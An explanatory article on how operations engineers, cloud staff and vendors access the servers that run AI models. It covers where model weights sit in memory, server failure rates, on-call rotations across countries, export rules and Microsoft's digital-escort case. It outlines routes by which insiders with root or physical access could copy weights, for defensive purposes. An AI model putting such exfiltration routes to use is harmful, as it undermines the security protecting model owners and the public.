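# Operations Staff Access to the Servers That Run AI Models

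## What is an inference host, and where does it keep the model weights?

Companies that sell access to large AI models run them on servers in data centers, often thousands of servers in several countries. When a server breaks, engineers log in to repair it. This routine work carries an unusual risk with AI models because the server usually holds a working copy of the model, which is a set of files that somebody can copy. The topic of operations staff access covers who these engineers are, what they can reach while they do their jobs, and how far a company can limit that access and still keep its service running.

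A large language model consists mostly of numbers. During training, a program adjusts billions or trillions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training text well. The finished numbers are the *model weights*. A report on AI security by RAND (2024), a US research organization, focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything costly that went into a model: the computing power, the data and the refinements to the training method.

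*Inference* means running a finished model. An *inference host* is a server, usually with several GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), that holds a model's weights and answers users' requests. A company's *serving fleet* is all the inference hosts that run its models. *Operators* are the people who keep the hosts running. They may work for the AI company, the cloud provider that owns the building, a contractor, or the hardware manufacturer.

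The DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells as a complete machine, is a fairly typical host. It weighs up to 168 kg and draws about 14.5 kW. It has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two conventional Intel processors with 2 to 4 TB of memory of their own, and eight 3.84 TB drives for cached data. It runs Linux. An administrator of any large computer system would recognize nearly everything except the GPUs, and staff manage the machine with the usual tools and habits of server administration.

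### From storage to GPU

Set-ups differ from company to company, but the weights typically travel to a host in five stages.

1. **Storage.** The weights begin as a group of large files in a central storage system. RAND advises owners to encrypt them, to keep them on secure servers and never on local devices, and to restrict who can physically get near them.
2. **The key.** An encrypted file is useless to the host without the decryption key. A separate key service usually holds it and releases it to machines that can prove their identity. No person types it in, because hosts restart at all hours and have to come back by themselves.
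3. **The host's disk.** Many hosts keep a local copy, so that a restart does not mean pulling a terabyte across the network again. The cache drives in the DGX B300 encrypt themselves, which helps against a thief who pulls out a locked drive and walks off with it. It does nothing against someone logged in to the running machine, for whom the drive decrypts everything as a matter of course.
4. **The host's memory.** The serving program reads the files into the server's main memory, by now in readable form.
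5. **GPU memory.** The program then copies the weights across to the GPUs.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on the theft of weights from rented hardware, describes GPU memory during inference as a stable, read-only store. The GPUs read the weights at every step of every answer but never change them, so the weights stay in the same place in memory for as long as the service runs. They are kept there as plaintext because decrypting them on every pass would slow the GPU down too much. Encrypting the weights in storage therefore protects only the stored copy, and a working host always has at least one readable copy in memory.

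### How big is a model?

The size of the weights is a single multiplication:

number of parameters × bytes per parameter = size

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 TB

A parameter is one of the model's trained numbers, and developers choose how much space to use for each. One byte is common. Using two bytes gives more precision but doubles the size of the weights, and using half a byte halves it.

Developers of closed models seldom publish their sizes, though RAND assumed in 2024 that the leading ones ran to terabytes. Openly released models are easier to check. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matches the example almost exactly, with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Spread evenly over the eight GPUs of a DGX B300, it would take up 125 GB of the 288 GB on each, and the rest could hold the working data of conversations in progress. So the whole model fits in one server with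 room to spare. (On its product page for a board with the same eight GPUs, NVIDIA gives 2.1 TB of total memory, where the guide to the DGX B300 has 2.3 TB. The model fits either way.)

Older GPUs have less memory. The deployment guide *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, from the makers of the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, specifies sixteen H800 or H200 GPUs, which in practice means two servers. One of its recipes puts some of the model's layers on one server and the rest on the other. Someone who copied the GPU memory of only one server would get part of the model, though the complete files may well be on both servers' disks.

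Newer models are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so its weights take up at least 1.4 TB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits in one DGX B300 and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200 GPUs. Eight B200s are too few because they have 1.4 TB of memory in total, which the weights alone would fill. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized sub-networks, for any one piece of text. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next piece may need a different 16.

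A company that ran one model on 8,000 GPUs, in groups of eight that each held a full copy of the weights, would have 1,000 copies in GPU memory at once. Some designs need more than one copy to produce a single answer. In one arrangement that vLLM's developers tested for K3, eight GPUs process the prompt and sixteen others generate the reply, and each group needs its own copy of the weights. Hardware is also getting denser. NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB of GPU memory for its rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72, enough for twenty copies of the one-terabyte model.

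Jain and colleagues point out that a model in training lives on a small number of closely managed clusters and changes constantly, whereas the finished version goes out to rented machines in many places and stays the same across millions of requests. Most copies of the weights are therefore on machines used for inference, which is also where the most machines need repair.

### Who controls what on a host

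Control over a server comes in layers, and different people may hold different layers. The table shows what each layer lets a person reach on an ordinary machine, if nobody has taken special steps to limit it.

| Layer | What it is | What its holder can in principle reach |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The serving program, such as vLLM | The weights it has loaded, and the prompts and answers that pass through it |
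| Container | A sealed-off environment in which the program runs | Everything inside: the program, its files and the GPUs it uses |
| Operating system | Linux, with its administrator account, "root" | Every file, every program's memory, every container and the GPU driver |
| Hypervisor | Software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | The memory and disks of every virtual machine on the host |
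| Management controller | A small separate computer inside the server, for remote repair | The power switch, the screen and keyboard, and often the choice of what the machine starts from |
| Physical access | Hands on the hardware | The drives, the chips and the wiring between them |

Some machines have no hypervisor, and the AI company's staff run the operating system directly on the hardware. On a rented virtual machine, the company's engineers may have root access, but this does not protect against the cloud provider's staff, who control the hypervisor underneath. Jain and colleagues write that the model's owner cannot audit the people who operate the infrastructure.

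The DGX B300's management controller has its own network connection and keeps working when the rest of the server will not start. It provides a remote screen and keyboard, and remote storage. NVIDIA's guide does not describe it as able to read GPU memory. On many servers, though, someone with access to these functions can restart the machine from their own disk image and look through the drives, unless the owner has locked the start-up settings or the drives. The restart would clear the weights from the GPUs, so the copy at risk is the one on disk.

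Jain and colleagues also cite a more sophisticated physical attack, called Hermes, in which an observer tapped the connection between a server's main processor and its GPU and rebuilt a neural network exactly from the traffic alone. Since an inference host loads its weights once, at start-up, the tap would presumably have to be in place by then. A technician who swaps parts and then restarts the server is present at that time.

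### Using a model, running its host, reading its weights

Millions of people are allowed to use large AI models through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a request and returns the model's answer, or through an app built on one. Neither gives them the weights, which is partly why companies sell access this way. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one developer as saying that it gives outsiders API access to keep the weights under control.

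API access can still be abused. In Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), researchers at the security firm Symantec describe a decoy AI service that logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Many came from people trying stolen keys or looking for unprotected models to run at someone else's expense. Rivals can also use an API to imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In both kinds of abuse, the original model stays on its owner's machines, and the owner can cancel a key or close an account after noticing the abuse.

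Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main worry, which is that a thief could run the model on outside hardware, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. The thief could probably also use further training to remove any caution the model has learned. RAND reckoned that a thief would need only two more things: the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. An individual is unlikely to own a suitable machine, such as a DGX B300, but the need for computing power would hardly stop a rival company or a government. RAND estimated at the time that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A leak can't be undone, and RAND counted at least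 one, arguably two, involving one of the most capable models of its day.

Very few people need that kind of access. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights freely, so a company can write rules that restrict it. At Anthropic in 2025, an employee who needed access to weights had to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expired automatically.

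Permission to administer a host is nominally separate from permission to read the weights, but the two are hard to keep separate on an ordinary server. Operators, who may have no interest in the weights, commonly work through *shell access*, an interactive login in which they can run commands of their choice, and they need root access for many repairs. A root user can open the files on the disk, inspect the serving program's memory, or alter the program so that it writes out what it has loaded. If the disk holds only an encrypted copy, a root user can usually request the key in the host's name, because the host has to be able to do that unattended. A person in full control of the machine can generally get at the weights in any way the machine can. A rule that allows operators to administer the host but not read the weights therefore depends on their honesty and on somebody checking the logs.

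A company can limit this access by giving operators a short list of approved commands instead of a shell, or by using confidential computing, hardware protection meant to shut out a machine's own administrators. Someone who can read the weights would also still have to get a terabyte out of the data center unnoticed. But software alone does not seem to be enough to protect the weights from someone who controls the whole host. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is jumbled, but they concede that anyone who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware can defeat this defense. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly counted as a "sophisticated insider" risk anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access to them, whether or not their work involved opening the files.

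## Who needs to get into these hosts, and what are they fixing?

Five groups may have a reason to work on an inference host. The AI company's on-call engineers, often called *site-reliability engineers* (SREs), keep the service available. The cloud provider's engineers maintain the machines and networks that the company rents. Data center technicians swap parts, and GPU and server manufacturers support their own products. Contractors may do almost any of this work, so their access depends on the job they have taken over.

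| Role | Usual task | Layer of control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's on-call engineer | Restart the serving program, move traffic, undo a bad update | Application, container, often the operating system | Error rates, response times, logs, recent changes, sometimes the requests that failed |
| Cloud provider's engineer | Take faulty machines out of service, repair the network | Hypervisor, management controller | Hardware error codes, network statistics |
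| Data-center technician | Reseat or replace a part | Physical access | Which part to change, and whether the machine then passes its tests |
| Vendor's support staff | Explain or repair a fault that the owner can't | Often none; physical access for repairs on site | Diagnostic files, the faulty part, or a short program that reproduces the fault |
| Outsourced support | Watch for alerts, or do a technician's work | Whatever the job requires | Alerts and written procedures |

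*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the technician's role in repairs at Google. A monitoring system notices a problem and takes the machine offline, and test software then runs it hard for many hours. If the machine fails, a diagnostic program picks the part most likely to be at fault from more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician unplugs and reconnects that part, or replaces it, and the testing starts again. The program works from temperatures, fan speeds, error messages and test results, and the technician needs no login. In a trial covering 225 repairs of machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, automatic diagnosis handled 93.9% of cases, up from 83.1% under the older hand-written rules. Expert technicians diagnose the difficult cases themselves.

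Some repairs have to wait for the manufacturer. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training cluster built on a new type of AI chip. The share of hardware failures the cluster recovered from automatically rose from 43% to 98% in five months, but repairing the broken servers still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

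### How often do hosts fail?

Many published failure counts come from training, where one broken server can stop a job on thousands of others. For example, Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and that hardware caused 78% of them.

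Inference hosts use the same kinds of hardware, but software seems to interrupt them far more often. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs that ran about 150 copies of various models at a time. The serving programs failed and restarted 5,762 times, or about twice a week per copy. In 4,443 cases (77%), the program came back on the same GPUs and the monitoring data showed no sign of serious GPU trouble. The other 1,319 cases were unclear, mostly because a GPU on the same host had reported a serious error that week or because the data did not identify the host. Only three separate episodes, two hangs and a memory error, clearly called for a GPU reset.

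No engineer had to log in for these restarts, because Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, restarts failed programs automatically. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. At the same failure rate, the fleet of 1,000 model copies imagined earlier would have about 300 restarts a day, far too many for people to handle one by one. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU training job, hardware would interrupt the fleet about twice a day. Both figures are rough extrapolations from quite different clusters.

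The NVIDIA count also leaves out any program that restarted 24 or more times in a week. Most were misconfigured deployments that crashed repeatedly without ever starting up, and an engineer has to investigate that kind of problem.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers failures that did reach an engineer. It reviews all 156 high-severity incidents in a Microsoft inference service from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the serving program, mainly with timeouts and exhausted resources. Another 20% began in the infrastructure and 16% in a model's configuration. Bad hosts accounted for only about six incidents.

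| What resolved the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond monitoring | 75 | 48% |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% |
| More capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restart | 14 | 9% |
| Rerouted traffic | 7 | 4% |
| Deleted deployment | 1 | 1% |

These categories do not record whether anyone logged in to a host. Engineers can usually monitor, restart, reroute and add capacity without doing so, so the 44 incidents that required a change to code or settings are the most likely to have involved logging in. Even in those incidents, engineers may have been able to work from logs alone.

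### Faults cured by a restart or a new host

GPU memory occasionally flips a bit. The hardware corrects single-bit errors but can't correct larger ones. NVIDIA lists several features that limit the damage on its recent GPUs, including one that confines an error to the affected program and one that replaces a bad row of memory with a spare. If the errors continue, operators replace the GPU.

The evidence is mixed on how common these errors are. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from a 1,168-GPU research cluster at the University of Illinois. The average time between errors there was over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware. In the 32,000-GPU training job, however, GPU memory was the leading cause of interruptions, at 22.9%. That job used a newer kind of memory, which may explain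 part of the difference. At Illinois, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

Links between GPUs also fail. A model spread over eight GPUs sends data across these links constantly, so a bad link can stop the whole host. Cui and colleagues counted a link error every 6.9 hours across the cluster. About a third of the affected jobs finished anyway, probably because the hardware detected the damaged data and sent it again. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) traced ten failures by error code in a 504-GPU training cluster, and six involved these links. One server failed twice in one day, about 50 minutes into one job and about 40 minutes into another, which is a good reason to take a suspect machine out of service.

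The GPU driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPU, can crash too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a small extra processor that does some of the driver's work. On the Illinois cluster, more than 99% of this processor's errors left the GPU unusable until operators rebooted the server. One such recovery took 23 hours because operators first *drained* the server, giving it no new jobs and waiting for existing ones to finish. An inference host should drain much faster, since most requests last seconds or minutes.

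NVIDIA's driver records many of these faults as numbered codes, called XIDs. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues match the codes to repairs:

- XID 13 usually means a mistake in the program, so restarting the program is enough.
- XID 94 is a memory error confined to one program, and the remedy is to reset the GPU.
- XID 79 means that the server has lost contact with the GPU, so it needs a reboot or a repair.

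An operator, or a script, can follow this list without seeing anything that the program had in memory.

### Faults that engineers can find from telemetry

*Telemetry* is the measurements that machines send out automatically, such as temperatures, error counts and response times, and it is the natural way to find a slow host. A slow host may still respond to every health check, but GPUs that share a model work in step, so the slowest one delays the rest. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovery in model serving, treats a persistently slow machine much like a broken one once its delays exceed the service's target.

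Engineers can also use telemetry to spot many bad rollouts, in which a new version or setting makes the service worse. An engineer compares the time of the change with the time the errors began, then reverses the change. Misconfigured deployment templates were the most common type of infrastructure failure at Microsoft, and missing or incorrect request headers caused about four-fifths of model configuration failures. Automatic alerts caught 74% of all the incidents before customers reported them.

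Request statistics can also guide a lasting repair. Microsoft's engineers noticed that connections were timing out while the model was still working on long requests. They changed how the service kept those connections open, and one customer's timeouts fell from 2.72% to 0.47% of requests between February and March 2025. Ranganathan and colleagues call this a directional association because other things may have changed in the same month.

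### Faults that may need a look inside a running program

A hang leaves much less evidence, and often there is no XID. One GPU waits for data that another never sends, and soon all of them are waiting. In the 32,000-GPU training job, 9% of interruptions came from a watchdog timer that stops the job when GPUs have waited too long for each other. Restarting brings the service back but destroys most of the evidence. If the hang recurs, an engineer may want to attach a debugger to the stuck program to see what each process is waiting for.

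Wrong output is harder still to notice because the host can look healthy and respond quickly. Sometimes a faulty chip makes arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta had to deal with this problem when it added AMD GPUs to its fleet. Software can also be at fault. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference programs, in which over 35% caused symptoms such as hangs or incorrect answers instead of a crash. This is a share of known bugs, so it does not show how often such failures happen in service.

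Operators do not always need access to a live host to deal with wrong output. They can run a calculation with a known answer on a suspect machine and replace the machine if the result is wrong. They can also try to reproduce a software bug on a test machine with an unimportant model. The difficult cases are problems that appear only under real traffic, on a particular combination of hardware, software and requests.

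According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), administrators of cloud AI services can generally use highly privileged access, such as a remote shell, during outages and other severe incidents. Apple adds that limits on this access are very hard to enforce while somebody is using it. For instance, an engineer trying to back up data from a live server might accidentally copy users' private data. Apple gave no figures and had a reason to stress the problem, since it was introducing a server without remote logins, but its description would surprise few server administrators.

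### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of engineers tracking down wrong output. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic started investigating late that month and found three bugs with overlapping effects.

One bug was a routing error. From August 5, the service sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for extremely long prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. To find this bug, engineers mainly needed to know which server had handled which request.

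Another began on August 25 with a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai characters. The text of the answers was the best clue to this problem, and engineers reversed the change on September 2.

The compiler bug took the most investigation. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an operation called *approximate top-k* quickly picks out the most likely ones. The compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, had a fault that sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the fault until Anthropic removed it in August, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

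The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug's behavior also changed depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so they could not rely on inspecting the running program to find it. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's internal privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the failed conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic does not estimate how long this delayed the investigation, and it describes other causes of delay. Its tests had missed the decline, symptoms varied between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change.

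These controls concerned conversations, which are held in the same memory as the weights on a running host. Anthropic does not mention anyone logging in to a host to fix these problems. For the compiler bug, its engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and sent it to the team responsible for the operation. The program gave correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU, so the team could presumably study the fault without access to Anthropic's servers.

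## What changes when the on-call shift moves from country to country?

Hosts can fail at any hour, so a company always needs engineers on duty. It can ask its staff to work nights, or hire in several time zones and pass the duty between offices so that each team works during its own daytime. Engineers call the second arrangement a *follow-the-sun rotation*. The staff sleep better, but more people need access to the hosts, and some of those people live under different laws.

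### How the rotation works

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter from the company's book on site reliability, assumes that two engineers are on duty at any time. An urgent alert, or "page", goes first to the *primary*. Depending on the team, the *secondary* either picks up pages that the primary misses or handles less urgent work. The primary typically has five minutes to respond if users depend on the service directly, because a service that aims for 99.99% availability can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter.

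If the primary can't solve the problem, they escalate it, often to the developers who wrote the software, who usually have their own 24-hour rotation. For long or complicated incidents, Google has a web tool that records progress and transfers roles from one person to the next. Such a record is especially useful in a follow-the-sun rotation because an unfinished incident passes to someone on another continent, who may need access to the same host. *On-Call*, a later Google chapter, explains that escalations still need human contacts because most teams have not fully automated their work.

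Google prefers to split on-call work between two sites when there is enough of it to justify both. Two sites let engineers avoid night shifts, which damage their health, and smaller rotations keep each engineer in practice. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, since people who rarely work on a system become overconfident or underconfident. However, a second site requires more coordination.

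The minimum team sizes come from a rule that engineers should spend no more than 25% of their time on call. With two people on duty in week-long shifts, a single site needs 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 engineers. For two sites, Google recommends at least six engineers at each, partly to keep each team large enough to function well. A follow-the-sun team therefore has at least twelve people, compared with a minimum of eight at a single site, so 50% more people may need access to the hosts.

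### Sixty engineers

Suppose an AI company has five such teams, each responsible for a different part of its serving system. With two sites per team and six engineers per site, that makes 60 people. If they all have standing access (permission they hold whether or not they are using it), the company has 60 × 168 = 10,080 person-hours of access a week.

The company could limit access to whoever is on duty, or give it only on request, for a few hours at a time. The last row of the table assumes twenty requests a week, or about two for every seven 12-hour shifts, which fits Google's aim that most shifts should have no pages.

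| Who has access | Calculation | Person-hours a week | Share of standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 engineers, all the time | 60 × 168 | 10,080 | 100% |
| The two on duty in each team | 10 × 168 | 1,680 | 16.7% |
| Engineers with an approved request | 20 × 4 | 80 | 0.8% |

A 99.2% reduction is less protective than it looks, because all 60 people can still ask for access, and a dishonest engineer can wait for a real fault and make a reasonable request. Four hours may also be plenty of time to copy a terabyte. The reduction protects better against an outsider who has taken over an engineer's account, because the account usually has no access and the outsider has to make a request that somebody might question.

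The figure also counts hours, not how much access each grant gives. Four hours on one host is a much smaller permission than four hours on a thousand. The 60 don't include the developers who take escalations, the cloud provider's staff or the hardware vendors.

### What a second country adds

The first new problem is that a government may order an engineer to help it. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to meaningfully resist a direct request from security forces or law enforcement. Background checks are little help because they are meant to find people who are already dishonest or compromised, and an order can reach an honest engineer years after the company hired them. Other governments can also compel people to help, but the limits on their powers and the chances of challenging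 an order in court vary, so a company has to assess the risk country by country.

Background checks also vary by country. Only US citizens can get the security clearances that some American government work requires, and an employer may be unable to buy an equivalent check abroad. Two engineers with the same job title and permissions may have gone through quite different vetting.

If a request made at three in the morning needs approval from the other site, the approver is probably asleep, and waking them could use up much of the 13 minutes. The secondary at the same site is awake and can approve quickly, but works in the same office and under the same government as the person asking. A company that worries mostly about stolen accounts might accept the secondary's approval. If it is more worried about legal compulsion, it has a reason to pay for an approver in another country who is on duty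 at that hour.

### Are model weights under export control?

Export rules can apply even to an engineer who never leaves the United States. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country is a *deemed export*, which the US government treats as an export to the person's country of citizenship. An American company might therefore need a license before letting a foreign employee in California see certain material.

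For a while, the weights of the largest models were on the control list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Sending them to any other country required a license. The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a listed group of countries. A contractor's staff may not have fit that description, so the rule could have treated a contractor's engineer differently from an employee doing the same repair.

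On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule was still legally in effect a year later, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the US export control written specifically for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the change removed a related rule on weights produced abroad. The new rule is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027. Deemed-export rules still apply to other controlled technology that an engineer might see at work.

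The same rule introduces restrictions on "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the term generally means using the computing power of chips in somebody else's data center, usually by renting it. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips. The restrictions are about customers, and mostly leave companies to decide which operators may log in, including engineers working from abroad.

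### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of remote maintenance across borders is Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The systems held the most sensitive information below the "classified" level, including material that directly supported military operations.

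The US Defense Department required anyone handling sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident, but many of Microsoft's cloud engineers were neither. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft had objected to the cost of hiring a separate, security-cleared US workforce to maintain government systems. Microsoft instead used *digital escorts*, US citizens with security clearances who entered commands on behalf of foreign engineers.

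A typical session began with a fault or an update. The escort and the engineer met in a Microsoft Teams chat, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or reading logs to find a problem. The engineer then wrote the commands and sent them to the escort, who pasted them into the government's system, so officially the engineer never had access to it.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. A job advertisement from Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, offered $18 to $28 an hour. Its main requirement was a security clearance, and it listed most of the technical skills as "nice to have". Many of the escorts had recently left the military and already had a clearance. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the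 system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something harmful, the escorts would have no idea.

People had raised this problem early on. A former Microsoft employee involved in the company's security strategy told an executive that the idea was too risky. Around 2016, a project manager helping to recruit escorts through Lockheed Martin warned Microsoft that the pay was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

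Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that the government had approved the process. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the idea, argued that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Microsoft told Fox News that all staff and contractors with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks. ProPublica's Dudley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department* that the company also had an internal review called "Lockbox" to decide whether a request was safe. These are real protections, but the background checks seem to have applied to the escorts, who had the access, and not necessarily to the engineers who decided what to type.

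The claim of government approval is partly true. The Defense Department's IT agency had accepted Microsoft's security plans, but when an agency spokesman asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts, none had heard of them. ProPublica later obtained the February 2025 plan. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, several paragraphs explained that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention that these personnel might be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might be contractors. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the outside assessor it paid, but not directly to federal officials.

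### What the government did

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems within days of the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", according to ProPublica. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds.

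The department's policy was less absolute than Hegseth's statement. His office said in August that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work, depending on their country, if they could only view the system. ProPublica reported that new requirements in September allowed only staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the system, and logs had to identify the escort and the foreign engineer, the engineer's country, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

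In December 2025, President Trump signed a defense law containing a further ban. ProPublica describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the provision as Section 1692 and instead describes it as a ban on citizens of countries of concern. A rule based on location would exclude an American working in Shanghai from the on-call rotation, while a rule based on citizenship would exclude a Chinese citizen working in Seattle.

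The Pentagon also investigated whether any of the China-based engineers had compromised national security. In 2026, it told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. ProPublica's reporting shows that there was a serious opportunity for espionage, but not that anybody used it.

### Can someone less expert supervise the work?

The engineer understood the commands but lacked permission to enter them, and the escort who entered them often did not understand them. An escort could still confirm who was asking, refuse an obviously unrelated request and end the session, but the job did not pay for the expertise needed to judge whether a command was safe.

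Logs only partly fill the gap. A log might show that an escort ran "fix_servers.sh" at 2:14 a.m., but someone qualified still has to find out what the script did. If they do that the next morning, they may be able to repair sabotage but can't recover weights that were copied.

The rule requiring qualified escorts is a sensible response, but it brings back the expense that Microsoft was trying to avoid, because an engineer who can judge every command could often do the repair alone. Microsoft may still save some money, since checking a proposed fix usually takes less time than finding it.

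Within an AI company's own on-call team, the skill gap should be much smaller. The primary and secondary engineers work on the same systems, and either can ask what an unfamiliar command does. Haste is more likely to be their weakness. Google warns that stress pushes on-call engineers to act out of habit, and that they may be tempted to assume the same cause when an alert arrives for the fourth time in a week. A colleague asked to approve the fourth identical repair would probably feel the same temptation.

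The comparison with Microsoft is closer when an outside specialist is doing the repair. A GPU manufacturer's engineer may know more about the chip's internal software than anyone at the company that bought it. If the company lets that engineer direct a repair through one of its own staff, it has largely recreated the digital escort, even if that employee is well paid and capable. It may do better to avoid the session by sending the specialist a small program that reproduces the fault, as Anthropic did with its compiler bug.

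Model weights are harder to leak than military documents because their files are much larger. An escort might paste a password or a short report into a chat window by mistake, but a terabyte of weights would not fit. A malicious command would have to send the weights out over the network, where other controls might catch it. But a small command could also do damage later, for instance by creating a hidden account, and an unqualified escort would be no more likely to notice that on an AI host than on a Pentagon server.

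An AI company could also keep the whole rotation in one country. By Google's minimum numbers, the five teams would need 40 engineers instead of 60, all working under the same laws. Some would have to answer pages at night, and the company would still need to ask where its cloud provider's and vendors' engineers were working.

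## Which diagnostic tools can expose the weights?

Most repairs don't require reading the weights, but some of the tools engineers use can read them anyway. The tools also differ in what they reveal about a model's *architecture* (the number, size and arrangement of its layers). A leaked architecture does far less harm than leaked weights, because a rival would still need to train the model.

| Tool | What it collects | Can it yield the weights? | Can it reveal the architecture? |
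|---|---|---|---|
| Health telemetry | Temperature, power draw, error counts | No | Partly, in experiments |
| Performance profiler | Timings, hardware counters, names of GPU routines | Not normally | Yes |
| Debugger | Memory and registers of a stopped program | Yes | Yes |
| Crash dump | Whatever was in memory at the time of the failure | Yes, unless it leaves memory out | Yes |
| Support bundle | Logs, settings, hardware reports | Only if it includes a dump | Often |
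| Management controller | Hardware health, plus a remote screen and keyboard | Not directly | Partly |

### Health telemetry

Monitoring software collects readings from the GPU driver every few seconds and sends them to a central database. The readings describe the condition of the hardware and contain nothing from the GPU's memory, so an engineer can't see any weights in them. The volume of data is also small. If each of eight GPUs sent 100 readings a second at four bytes each, the host would send 8 × 100 × 4 = 3,200 bytes a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about ten years.

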